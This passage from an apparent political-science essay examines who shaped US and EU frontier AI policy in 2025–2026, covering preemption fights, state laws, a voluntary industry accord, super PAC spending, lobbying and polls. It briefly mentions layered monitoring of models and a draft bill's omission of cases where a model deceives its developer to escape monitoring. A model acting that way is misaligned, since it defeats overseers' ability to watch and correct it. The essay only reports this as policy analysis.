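In February 2025 the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI and Google replied in March, and both asked for federal preemption, meaning a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same matter. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025), a law article critical of the companies, quotes how they framed these requests. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a global competition that policy decisions would settle.

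House Republicans then put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their budget bill, which the House passed on 22 May. The Byrd rule limits what senators may put into a budget bill that can pass by simple majority, so senators on the Commerce Committee rewrote the clause to require states to comply with the moratorium if they wanted federal broadband money, according to *The moratorium fight continues* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

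OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz wanted federal law to displace state law, though they did not all endorse every version of the clause. Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium, calling it far too blunt when Congress had no standard of its own to replace the state laws. Forty state attorneys general from both parties also objected, as did 17 Republican governors and many online child safety groups.

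Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, briefly agreed with Ted Cruz, the chairman of the Commerce Committee, on a five-year version of the clause with exceptions for some state laws. She then withdrew her support and, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell, proposed removing the clause. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The vote count makes the defeat look more complete than it was. Cruz voted to remove the clause after the compromise collapsed, since there was nothing left to gain by supporting it. A researcher who read only the roll call would conclude that almost nobody in the Senate wanted preemption, but a day earlier its supporters had been close to winning a version of it. The vote does show that OpenAI, Google, Meta and a large investor could lose even with the House majority on their side.

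### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models. It called for a code of practice explaining how companies could meet those duties. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies.

The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and about a thousand companies, academics and civil society groups could comment. The experts produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. In February 2025, Google objected to mandatory testing by outsiders, among other things, and Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said his company would not sign the code as it stood.

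The third draft moved somewhat towards the companies' position. It made assessing the risk of large-scale discrimination optional, which angered civil rights groups, and it loosened some of the copyright commitments. But the final version, published on 10 July, still required outside evaluation of the riskiest models in most cases. Executives of large European firms had asked that month for a two-year pause in applying the Act, and the Commission refused.

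OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Google also signed, but complained that the Act and the code could slow down AI in Europe. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A signature is weak evidence that a company liked the text. Google would otherwise have had to prove its compliance to the same Commission some other way, and it may have signed because that was worse. Meta's refusal changed less than it seems to, because the Act's duties apply to Meta anyway.

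### Two state laws about disclosure

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise him on frontier AI. Wiener tried again in January 2025 with SB 53, a modest bill that protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster. In June the governor's experts recommended more disclosure by developers, and in July Wiener amended the bill to require it. Developers would have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the largest would need outside auditors from 2030.

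OpenAI and Meta lobbied against SB 53. Trade groups that Google belongs to opposed it, as did Andreessen Horowitz's policy staff, who argued that states should leave the regulation of AI development to Congress. In August OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with the federal government. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September. By then legislators had removed the outside audits. They also gave OpenAI part of what it had asked for by allowing the state to accept incident reports made under equivalent federal rules. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto, and OpenAI and Meta both welcomed it.

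Two Democrats, Alex Bores in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the state Senate, introduced New York's RAISE Act. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that it was too broad and could punish small mistakes heavily. Andreessen Horowitz and the trade groups wanted Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it, and a super PAC backed by the firm's founders later announced it would spend money against Bores.

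In December, Hochul agreed to sign the bill if legislators amended it the following year, and the amendments replaced much of the original with text close to California's. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept some stricter terms, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. It also created an office to supervise developers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and said they still wanted a federal law. Hochul made the agreement about a week after President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so she went against the White House while making concessions to the industry.

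While both bills were still pending, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that legislators in several states had turned from liability towards transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047. A company that loses a vote on a disclosure bill in 2025 may therefore still be benefiting from the 2024 veto of SB 1047.

### The accord that Zuckerberg drafted

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta got the idea for the White House Accord from a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who sat next to him at a state dinner for Xi Jinping in September 2026, according to Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent a draft to other executives before their lunch with Trump on 29 September. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, five people familiar with the meeting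 described Zuckerberg to Politico as the chief architect, and two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped to shape the text. All of these sources are anonymous, but several people told two news organisations much the same story within a day.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord, accepting four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Developers should monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. The Accord set no penalties or timeline. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that the companies should police themselves. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos came to the lunch,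 but neither company signed.

On 16 September, a coalition including three groups that had sponsored SB 1047 sent Senate leaders a letter urging them to have the government, not the companies, set mandatory safety standards, and to leave stronger state laws alone. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has published the letter (ARI, 2026). Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill the same week. Senator Adam Schiff of California wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation".

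Two weeks later the companies had a voluntary agreement and Congress had passed nothing. Congress had been slow before the Accord too, so this doesn't show that the Accord stopped a law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) shows that the signatories and the administration already disagreed about what the Accord meant. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, still an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility for safety. Zuckerberg also called it a start, but meant that the whole industry could agree on it.

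The Accord commits companies to hiring outside auditors, a requirement that California legislators had removed from SB 53 a year earlier, while companies were lobbying against the bill. On 3 December 2026 the administration's task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for the Accord's four main goals, according to Semafor's account in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December, whereas California's requirement would have started in 2030. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. But missing an Accord deadline breaks no law, and the companies helped set the deadlines.

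### Counting the winners

| Decision | Who started it | OpenAI, Google and Meta | Anthropic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Senator Wiener, with safety groups | All opposed | Cautious support after amendments | Governor vetoed it |
| Moratorium on state laws | House Republicans | All wanted federal law to override state law | Opposed | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| EU Code of Practice | European Commission, under the AI Act | OpenAI and Google signed; Meta refused | Signed | In use |
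| SB 53 | Senator Wiener | OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it; Google's trade groups opposed it | Endorsed | Law |
| RAISE Act | Bores and Gounardes | OpenAI welcomed the final version; trade groups wanted a veto | Criticised an early version, welcomed the final one | Law, after a rewrite |
| White House Accord | Zuckerberg of Meta | All signed | Signed | Signed, voluntary |

The simplest way to find the winners is to check whether each measure passed. On this passage count, developers win if a measure that would bind them fails, or if one that would free them from other rules passes. On the text count, they win if the wording moved towards what they had said they wanted.

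| Decision | Passage count | Text count |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Win: it failed | Win: legislators had already weakened it |
| Moratorium | Loss: it failed | Loss: senators shortened it, then removed it |
| EU Code | Loss: it took effect | Partial win: drafters softened some duties and kept others |
| SB 53 | Loss: it passed | Win: legislators dropped the outside audits |
| RAISE Act | Loss: it passed | Win: lower fines and text close to California's |
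| Accord | Loss: the companies took on commitments | Win: a developer wrote the first draft |
| **Developers' wins** | **1 of 6** | **5 of 6** |

Developers lose nearly all six decisions when wins are counted by passage, and win nearly all of them when wins are counted by text. Two awkward cases account for some of the gap. It makes little sense to call the Accord a defeat for the companies whose executives drafted it, and the EU code moved both toward and away from what developers wanted. Without those two cases, developers still win only one of four decisions by passage and three of four by text.

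Passage is the better measure of whether developers can stop a government from acting, and in 2025 they mostly couldn't. The text count is better for measuring how much a law burdens them. But it counts every concession as a victory, and a legislator may put a demand into a first draft intending to give it up later.

The text count also depends on the starting point, as the credit for New Haven's Oak Street did. Between July and September 2025, SB 53 moved towards the developers' position because it lost its audit requirement. Between January and September, it moved away from their position, because Senator Wiener's original bill contained no duty to publish anything. The final law is much lighter than Wiener's earlier SB 1047, which required developers to be able to shut a model down.

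Dahl's rough test counts initiatives and vetoes. With one credit for each decision, it credits Newsom for his veto, Blackburn and Cantwell jointly for removing the moratorium, the Commission for the code, Wiener for SB 53, Bores and Gounardes jointly for the RAISE Act, and Zuckerberg for the remaining decision. Five of the six credits go to people in public office, which seems to be good support for Dahl's view that politicians are more than agents of other people's interests. The politicians look less independent when one considers who wrote the terms. Hochul rewrote the bill that Bores and Gounardes had passed, bringing it nearer to what the companies would accept, and Dahl's test gives her no credit for it.

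### Do the developers form one group?

The ruling-elite test starts with a well-defined group, and developers do not clearly form one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta took the same public side on only one of the six decisions, the Accord. Anthropic broke with the others over SB 1047, the moratorium and SB 53, and Meta differed from the other three on the EU code. On the RAISE Act, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed a law that trade groups had wanted Hochul to veto.

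The four did get what they wanted on the Accord, while others were asking for binding standards. But one success doesn't show that a group regularly prevails. The case is also weak because the companies' promises in the Accord leave room for later laws, so a coalition that wants mandatory rules could still win them.

A researcher could drop Anthropic and define the group as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. These four opposed SB 1047, supported preemption in 2025 and opposed SB 53, Google through its trade groups. They won on SB 1047 but lost the other two, so they did not win "regularly" either. This definition also breaks Dahl's rule against drawing a group's boundary after the event.

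Anthropic was on the winning side more often than the other three companies. It lost on SB 1047, which it had supported only mildly, and won on the other five decisions. This record does not show that Anthropic is the most powerful developer. It endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, when legislators had already removed the audits. A company that tends to back moderate bills that are likely to pass will win often without changing the outcome, like the invented chamber of commerce that wins all its votes on street lighting. The changes legislators made to SB 1047 after Anthropic's letter are better evidence of its influence, although the bill still failed.

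The four companies come closest to a shared demand on a single national standard. OpenAI, Google and Meta have asked for federal law to override state laws. Anthropic opposed the moratorium because Congress offered nothing in place of state laws, but when it endorsed SB 53 it also said it would rather see one federal law than a patchwork. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the main House bill and thought it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Hashim edits Transformer and wants strong rules, and many safety advocates made similar criticisms. If he is right, Anthropic is closer to the other three on federal law than its record in the table suggests.

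The developers have not won preemption, the demand they share. The House voted for it in 2025, but the Senate removed it. Its supporters tried to add it to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. After that, it was no longer clear that they could get it even from politicians who supported their other demands.

### Preemption and three bills in December 2026

In its national AI framework of March 2026, the administration asked Congress to override state AI laws (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). The framework had no legal force. In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), two former officials, Tom Wheeler and Bill Baer, complained that it consisted mostly of things "Congress should" do and avoided the question of who would oversee the few firms that make the main decisions.

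On 4 June two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its central bargain as a federal safety regime in return for three years without state rules. The draft could have overridden the three state frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

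Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found the federal draft stronger than the California and New York laws in some ways and weaker in others. The draft did not require a catastrophe to come from a single incident, and a developer might have to report a critical safety incident even if nobody had been hurt. But it applied only to companies with revenue above $50 million, and it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

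Even so, the argument centered on preemption. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework so far for frontier safety but thought its override of state laws made it harmful on balance (Bullock 2026, in *Congress Should Do Something*). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and told reporters that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts, according to a story ArcaMax carried.

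The sponsors gave way in part. They narrowed the override over seven weeks of comments, according to a statement on Capitol Releases, and introduced the bill as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, lists three Republicans and three Democrats behind it. The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, accept outside audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. The bill would still override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, but would generally leave states free to regulate how people use AI, according to a Foundation for American Innovation essay supporting it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was still pending in committee.

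Senate negotiators drafted their own version in September. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would have overridden state AI laws, which would have given developers preemption, but it would also have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

By December the main proposals would no longer override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. They describe three proposals: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act; the MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December; and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would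 let the government block dangerous ones.

The bills differ in how much power they give the government. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would make a developer get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues note would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. This requirement also resembles the licensing that OpenAI wanted in 2023. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even staff use them, make developers liable for harm that their models do to others without being instructed to, and let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities.

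FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent organisations to do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a set of comments on an earlier blueprint for frontier rules, questions whether they are needed. It says that because there are only about five frontier labs, government testers might be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. It adds that a requirement to test before release is only as strong as the staff and tools of the agency that enforces it.

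The bills' political prospects are less certain than their contents. Voters in Transformer's poll wanted the next president to back a slowdown in AI, and Democrats will control Congress from January, which should help bills that their members wrote. But the revised FRONTIER Act, which dropped its override, has lost its Republican co-author, Obernolte, although Trahan says they are still talking. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three bills. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Trump told foreign leaders in November that he opposed any form of robust regulation. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce their proposals and find out which developers still object.

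## Campaign money and the 2026 US elections

The members of Congress who will take up those bills in January won their seats in November 2026, after people with money in AI spent heavily to influence the elections. Party nominations were one of the issue areas Dahl studied in New Haven, where the notables did not help choose candidates. The AI donors, by contrast, openly tried to pick candidates. Their success is easier to check than that of most political spending, because super PACs must report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) which candidates they spend money to support or oppose.

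### Two rival networks

Leading the Future, the larger of two super PAC networks, started in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna committed $50 million. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, notes that the couple had never made political donations close to that size. The network backs Republicans through a super PAC called American Mission and Democrats through one called Think Big.

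Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes Leading the Future's stated mission, which is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, along with the politicians who support them. The group followed the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent heavily in 2024 to punish the industry's critics and reward its friends in both parties. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, had advised Fairshake.

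Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Its main organisation, Public First Action, is a nonprofit headed by Brad Carson, with affiliated super PACs. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million on condition that it spend none of the money on elections, and Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million of his own. The condition matters less than it sounds, because Anthropic's money can pay for public education and leave other donations free for campaigns. By the end of June 2026 the group had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It doesn't publish a donor list.

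The two networks disagree less about policy than their advertising suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) found that both accept some regulation and want to protect children online. They differ mainly over preemption. Leading the Future wants a single national framework, while Public First has fought attempts to override state laws. Carson says he could accept an override if Congress passed comprehensive rules.

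Published totals for this money count different things. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on money in politics, puts giving by AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That total covers gifts to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors, whether or not the money has been spent, and includes giving by both Anthropic and its opponents. Spending on races was much lower. Stan reports $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, based on a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Neither figure covers everything. Meta, for example, set aside $65 million of its own for state elections, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026).

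### The primaries and Alex Bores

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026), an analysis of FEC records for the Intercept, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42 percent, supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future, which supports New York's RAISE Act as enacted, spent about $8 million against him, largely because he had sponsored a stricter version.

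Bores's supporters spent far more than his opponents. Stan puts Public First's spending for him at about $15 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts the total at $19 million by including other groups that favour AI safety rules. Bores still lost on 23 June, finishing second to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won 39 percent of the vote.

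Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores and he lost, but it is hard to see what the group gained in policy. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and he supports a moratorium on data centres, which Bores does not. On election night he told the two big AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, suggested afterwards, in an article reposted by the advocacy group Encode, that Leading the Future might have done better to back Bores.

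The networks did much better in other primaries. By early July, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won, two were awaiting their elections, and one, Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, had lost. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. Many of these races were not close, which makes the records less impressive. Fox News reported that Leading the Future claimed victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois and used them to justify expanding into more primaries.

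Fairshake's record in 2026 shows how much a spender's choice of races can inflate its success rate. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) sorts Fairshake's races by how competitive they were. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its success rate was 91 percent overall, but 56 percent in the competitive races, where money might have mattered. Dahl's rule that only disputed decisions count as evidence of power applies just as well to elections.

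### November

After the Bores race, the networks spent much less on contested races. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. His analysis, published on 29 October, misses the last days of the campaign and depends on which races the independent forecasters considered contested. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes the same analysis, adds that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and had reported $34 million in hand. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent. Dahl had warned that a resource has no effect until its owner uses it, and the group left this money unused in an election that decided control of both houses.

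The network spent more on South Carolina's Senate race, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham, than on any other competitive race. Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The table gives White's figures for AI money in nine competitive races. The Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group outside both networks.

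| Race | Main AI spending | Amount | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, for Graham (R) | $4.1 million | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Rogers (R) | $1.0 million | Rogers lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, for Marques (R) in his primary | $960,000 | Marques lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Collins (R) | $810,000 | Collins lost |
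| Colorado, 8th district | Public First, against Evans (R) | $600,000 | Evans lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, for Buckhout (R) in her primary | $509,000 | Buckhout lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, for Ricketts (R) in his primary | $263,000 | Ricketts won |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Hinson (R) | $171,000 | Hinson lost |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future and others, for Marshall (R) | $81,000 | Marshall lost |

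The spenders got the result they wanted in two of the nine races, Colorado and Nebraska, and Public First was the spender in both. Leading the Future lost both of its races among the nine. In North Carolina, a third organisation, the Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger AI rules, spent $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election.

Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's efforts against regulation. That is generous, since Public First's own candidate in Alabama also lost. All the losing candidates in the table were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took control of Congress. Marshall lost in Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $81,000, and Ken Paxton lost the Senate race in Texas, where White records no AI super PAC money. Graham may well have lost because she was a Republican in 2026. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes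 the Democratic victories partly to voters' anger over data centres. If he is right, AI money may have hurt the candidates it was meant to help, but the results alone can't separate that effect from the national swing.

### Lobbying

Companies also pay to lobby whoever wins, and federal law requires them to report this spending every quarter. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026), Washington lobbyists received a record of almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. The table shows six companies' reported lobbying spending on all subjects, in millions of dollars. The 2025 figures come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) and, for Anthropic, from Quartz (2026). The 2026 figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More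 Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

| Company | All of 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 13.1 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 9.4 | – | 3.0 |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | – | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Meta spent another $5.9 million on lobbying between July and September, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). That brings its total since the start of 2025 to about $45 million, more than half of what all the AI super PACs spent on congressional races. That total includes lobbying on other subjects, such as child safety and privacy, and no filing shows how much concerned rules for frontier models.

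The two newer developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, still spend little on lobbying by comparison, and they or their leaders have put far more into campaign groups than into lobbying. The Brockmans' commitment to Leading the Future is about ten times what OpenAI reported spending on lobbying in 2025 and the first half of 2026. Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action is about three times its lobbying spending over the same period.

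Lobbying has no election results, so nobody can count its wins and losses as White counts Fairshake's. Companies may also lobby more because they are in trouble. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 23 percent more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while both parties were criticising the industry. The increase could mean that the companies were gaining influence or that they feared losing it.

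Direct gifts to candidates also look more like payments for access than attempts to change who wins. According to White's newsletter, Citation Needed, donors linked to the AI industry gave $108,887 to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats. Both men held safe seats and won. Donors trying to influence a close election would have given elsewhere, but these gifts might make sense for donors who wanted access to the leaders of both parties.

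### What a result can prove

Dahl measured power as the chance of an outcome with someone's action minus the chance without it, and the same measure applies to these races. Lasher was the favourite before Leading the Future's advertisements ran. If Bores had a 75 percent chance of losing without them and an 80 percent chance with them, the network's power over that result was 0.05, even though its side won. The true number might be negative, because the attacks may have brought Bores attention and donors. Axios reported that he was polling in single digits before the network singled him out, and he told the Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

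Likewise, a loss doesn't show that the money had no effect. If the $4 million raised Graham's chance of winning from 10 to 40 percent, it had a large effect even though she lost. Spenders also choose their races, which biases their win-loss records in both directions. A network looks more powerful than it is if it funds safe candidates, and weaker if it funds candidates in trouble.

Money may also influence people who never appear in a spending report. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the networks are partly signaling to other politicians that they will be targets if they write AI rules without the industry's agreement. Carson told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that Public First's support is meant to assure candidates that the "Death Star" won't destroy them for raising the subject.

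Counting election results could miss much of a super PAC's influence. Suppose that 40 legislators each have a 50 percent chance of sponsoring a strict AI bill, and that a super PAC's attack on one of their colleagues lowers that chance to 30 percent. The expected number of sponsors drops from 20 to 12 whether or not the colleague keeps his seat, but the FEC's records would show spending in only one race.

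Deterrence of this kind is plausible, since CNBC points out that Congress passed a major cryptocurrency law after Fairshake's spending in 2024. But it works only if legislators believe the threat. Fairshake took credit for Sherrod Brown's defeat in the 2024 Ohio Senate race, and in 2026 Brown won a seat back even though the crypto industry spent $64 million against him. White thinks legislators now have much less reason to be afraid. For AI, the winner of the Bores race also wanted regulation, and the strongest federal bills appeared after the November results. Some legislators may still have kept quiet. To find them, a researcher would have to compare early drafts with later ones, or ask congressional staff which ideas their bosses dropped and why.

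Some of the spending is also hard to trace. In May the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that American Mission and Think Big had hidden what they were buying by paying through shell companies, according to *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026). The Intercept reported that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. The filings still show which candidates the money was for, but give less detail on how the network tried to help them.

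### A few donors or rival ones

The Campaign Legal Center makes the fullest case for an elite reading. It describes the donors as an "incredibly small" group whose money helps decide who can run, who wins and what legislators support, while the concerns of ordinary voters go unheard. The money is concentrated, and no group of worried residents could match it. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future raised $25 million in the first quarter of the year, all of it from venture capitalists.

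A pluralist would answer that the donors opposed one another. According to a count that Rogelberg cites, groups that wanted stricter rules had spent nearly $28 million on federal races by late June, and groups that wanted lighter rules had spent $22 million. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI overlooked the groups that wanted stricter rules when he told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. The center's $180 million figure combines both sides, which makes them look like a single force.

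The two sides competed less directly than those totals suggest. About $19 million of the $28 million went to help Bores, and about $8 million of the $22 million went to defeat him. That left $9 million and $14 million, most of which went to races where the other side spent little or nothing. As of June, Kovacevich knew of no other seat that both camps had fought over, so voters in most districts saw advertisements from one network at most.

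By Dahl's test, neither network is a ruling elite. Leading the Future is a well-defined group with a clear demand, but it has not won preemption or kept its opponents out of Congress. The donors as a whole fail at an earlier step of the test because they disagree about that demand. Both networks have an interest in who gets elected and the money to spend on it, and both were willing to accept a federal framework under which the companies keep developing more capable models. In the Manhattan race, neither spent money on a candidate who wanted to stop building data centres.

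Lasher did want that, and he won. His victory is good evidence that the AI donors could not choose Manhattan's representative, but weaker evidence that voters can resist big donors in general, because Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, had put $10 million behind him.

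## How far public opinion reaches AI policy

Voters elect politicians, who then decide many matters that never came up in the campaign. Dahl thought voters had some influence over those decisions, because politicians who want to be re-elected try to guess what voters will accept. If he was right, people who have never read an AI bill may still affect what goes into one.

### Influence by anticipation

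In *Who Governs?* Dahl judged that most citizens of New Haven had a "moderate degree" of indirect influence, which comes from officials acting on what they think voters want. The exceptions were people who didn't vote and had no influential contact with anyone who did. Suppose a senator has a 60 percent chance of supporting a strict AI bill because she thinks her voters care about AI, and would have a 40 percent chance if she thought they didn't. By Dahl's measure, the voters' power over her decision is the difference, 0.20, even if none of them has ever written to her. She may have misjudged them, in which case she will move towards something they don't want.

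Walker (1966), in *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy*, objected that business leaders have indirect influence too. He used "elitist" for theorists, including Dahl, who think democracy works through leaders competing for the votes of a mostly passive public, which is a different claim from Hunter's or Mills's. Walker thought a skilful politician was unlikely to propose anything that would unite the business community against him, and that newcomers soon learned which issues to avoid. He cited Edward Banfield's study of Chicago. Banfield believed that the city's twenty or thirty wealthiest men could destroy or capture its party machine if they acted together and spent all their wealth on it.

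The public's influence is hard to measure when other pressures offset it. If fear of voters raises a senator's chance of supporting a bill from 40 to 60 percent, and fear of a super PAC lowers it back to 40, then voters and donors have each moved her by 20 points, but her voting record would look as if neither had mattered. Politicians' anticipation of how others will react can work in the public's favour, as it sometimes did in Hunter's Atlanta, but it can also cancel out the effect of what the public wants.

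Walker also doubted that quiet citizens were satisfied. Nelson Polsby had argued that researchers shouldn't assume people have grievances they never express. Walker answered that Black Americans had stayed out of politics partly because of a long history of violent repression. On his account, the public has most influence when it organises, because social movements can put issues on the agenda that cautious politicians would have avoided. He thought that theorists who credited change to clever leaders had trouble explaining laws such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

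### The polls of 2026

Politicians can only anticipate opinions that voters have, or seem to have. Polls on AI regulation agree unusually closely. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation in October and 12 percent wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74 percent), Republicans (61 percent) and independents (56 percent) wanted more. Navigator works with Democratic pollsters, but Rasmussen Reports, which conservatives cite more often, had found much the same a month earlier. In its *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, nearly two-thirds of voters wanted the government to regulate AI.

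Support in Navigator's polling had risen six points since December 2025. If each poll questioned 1,000 people, chance alone could easily produce a gap of about four points, so a rise of six would probably be real, though not large.

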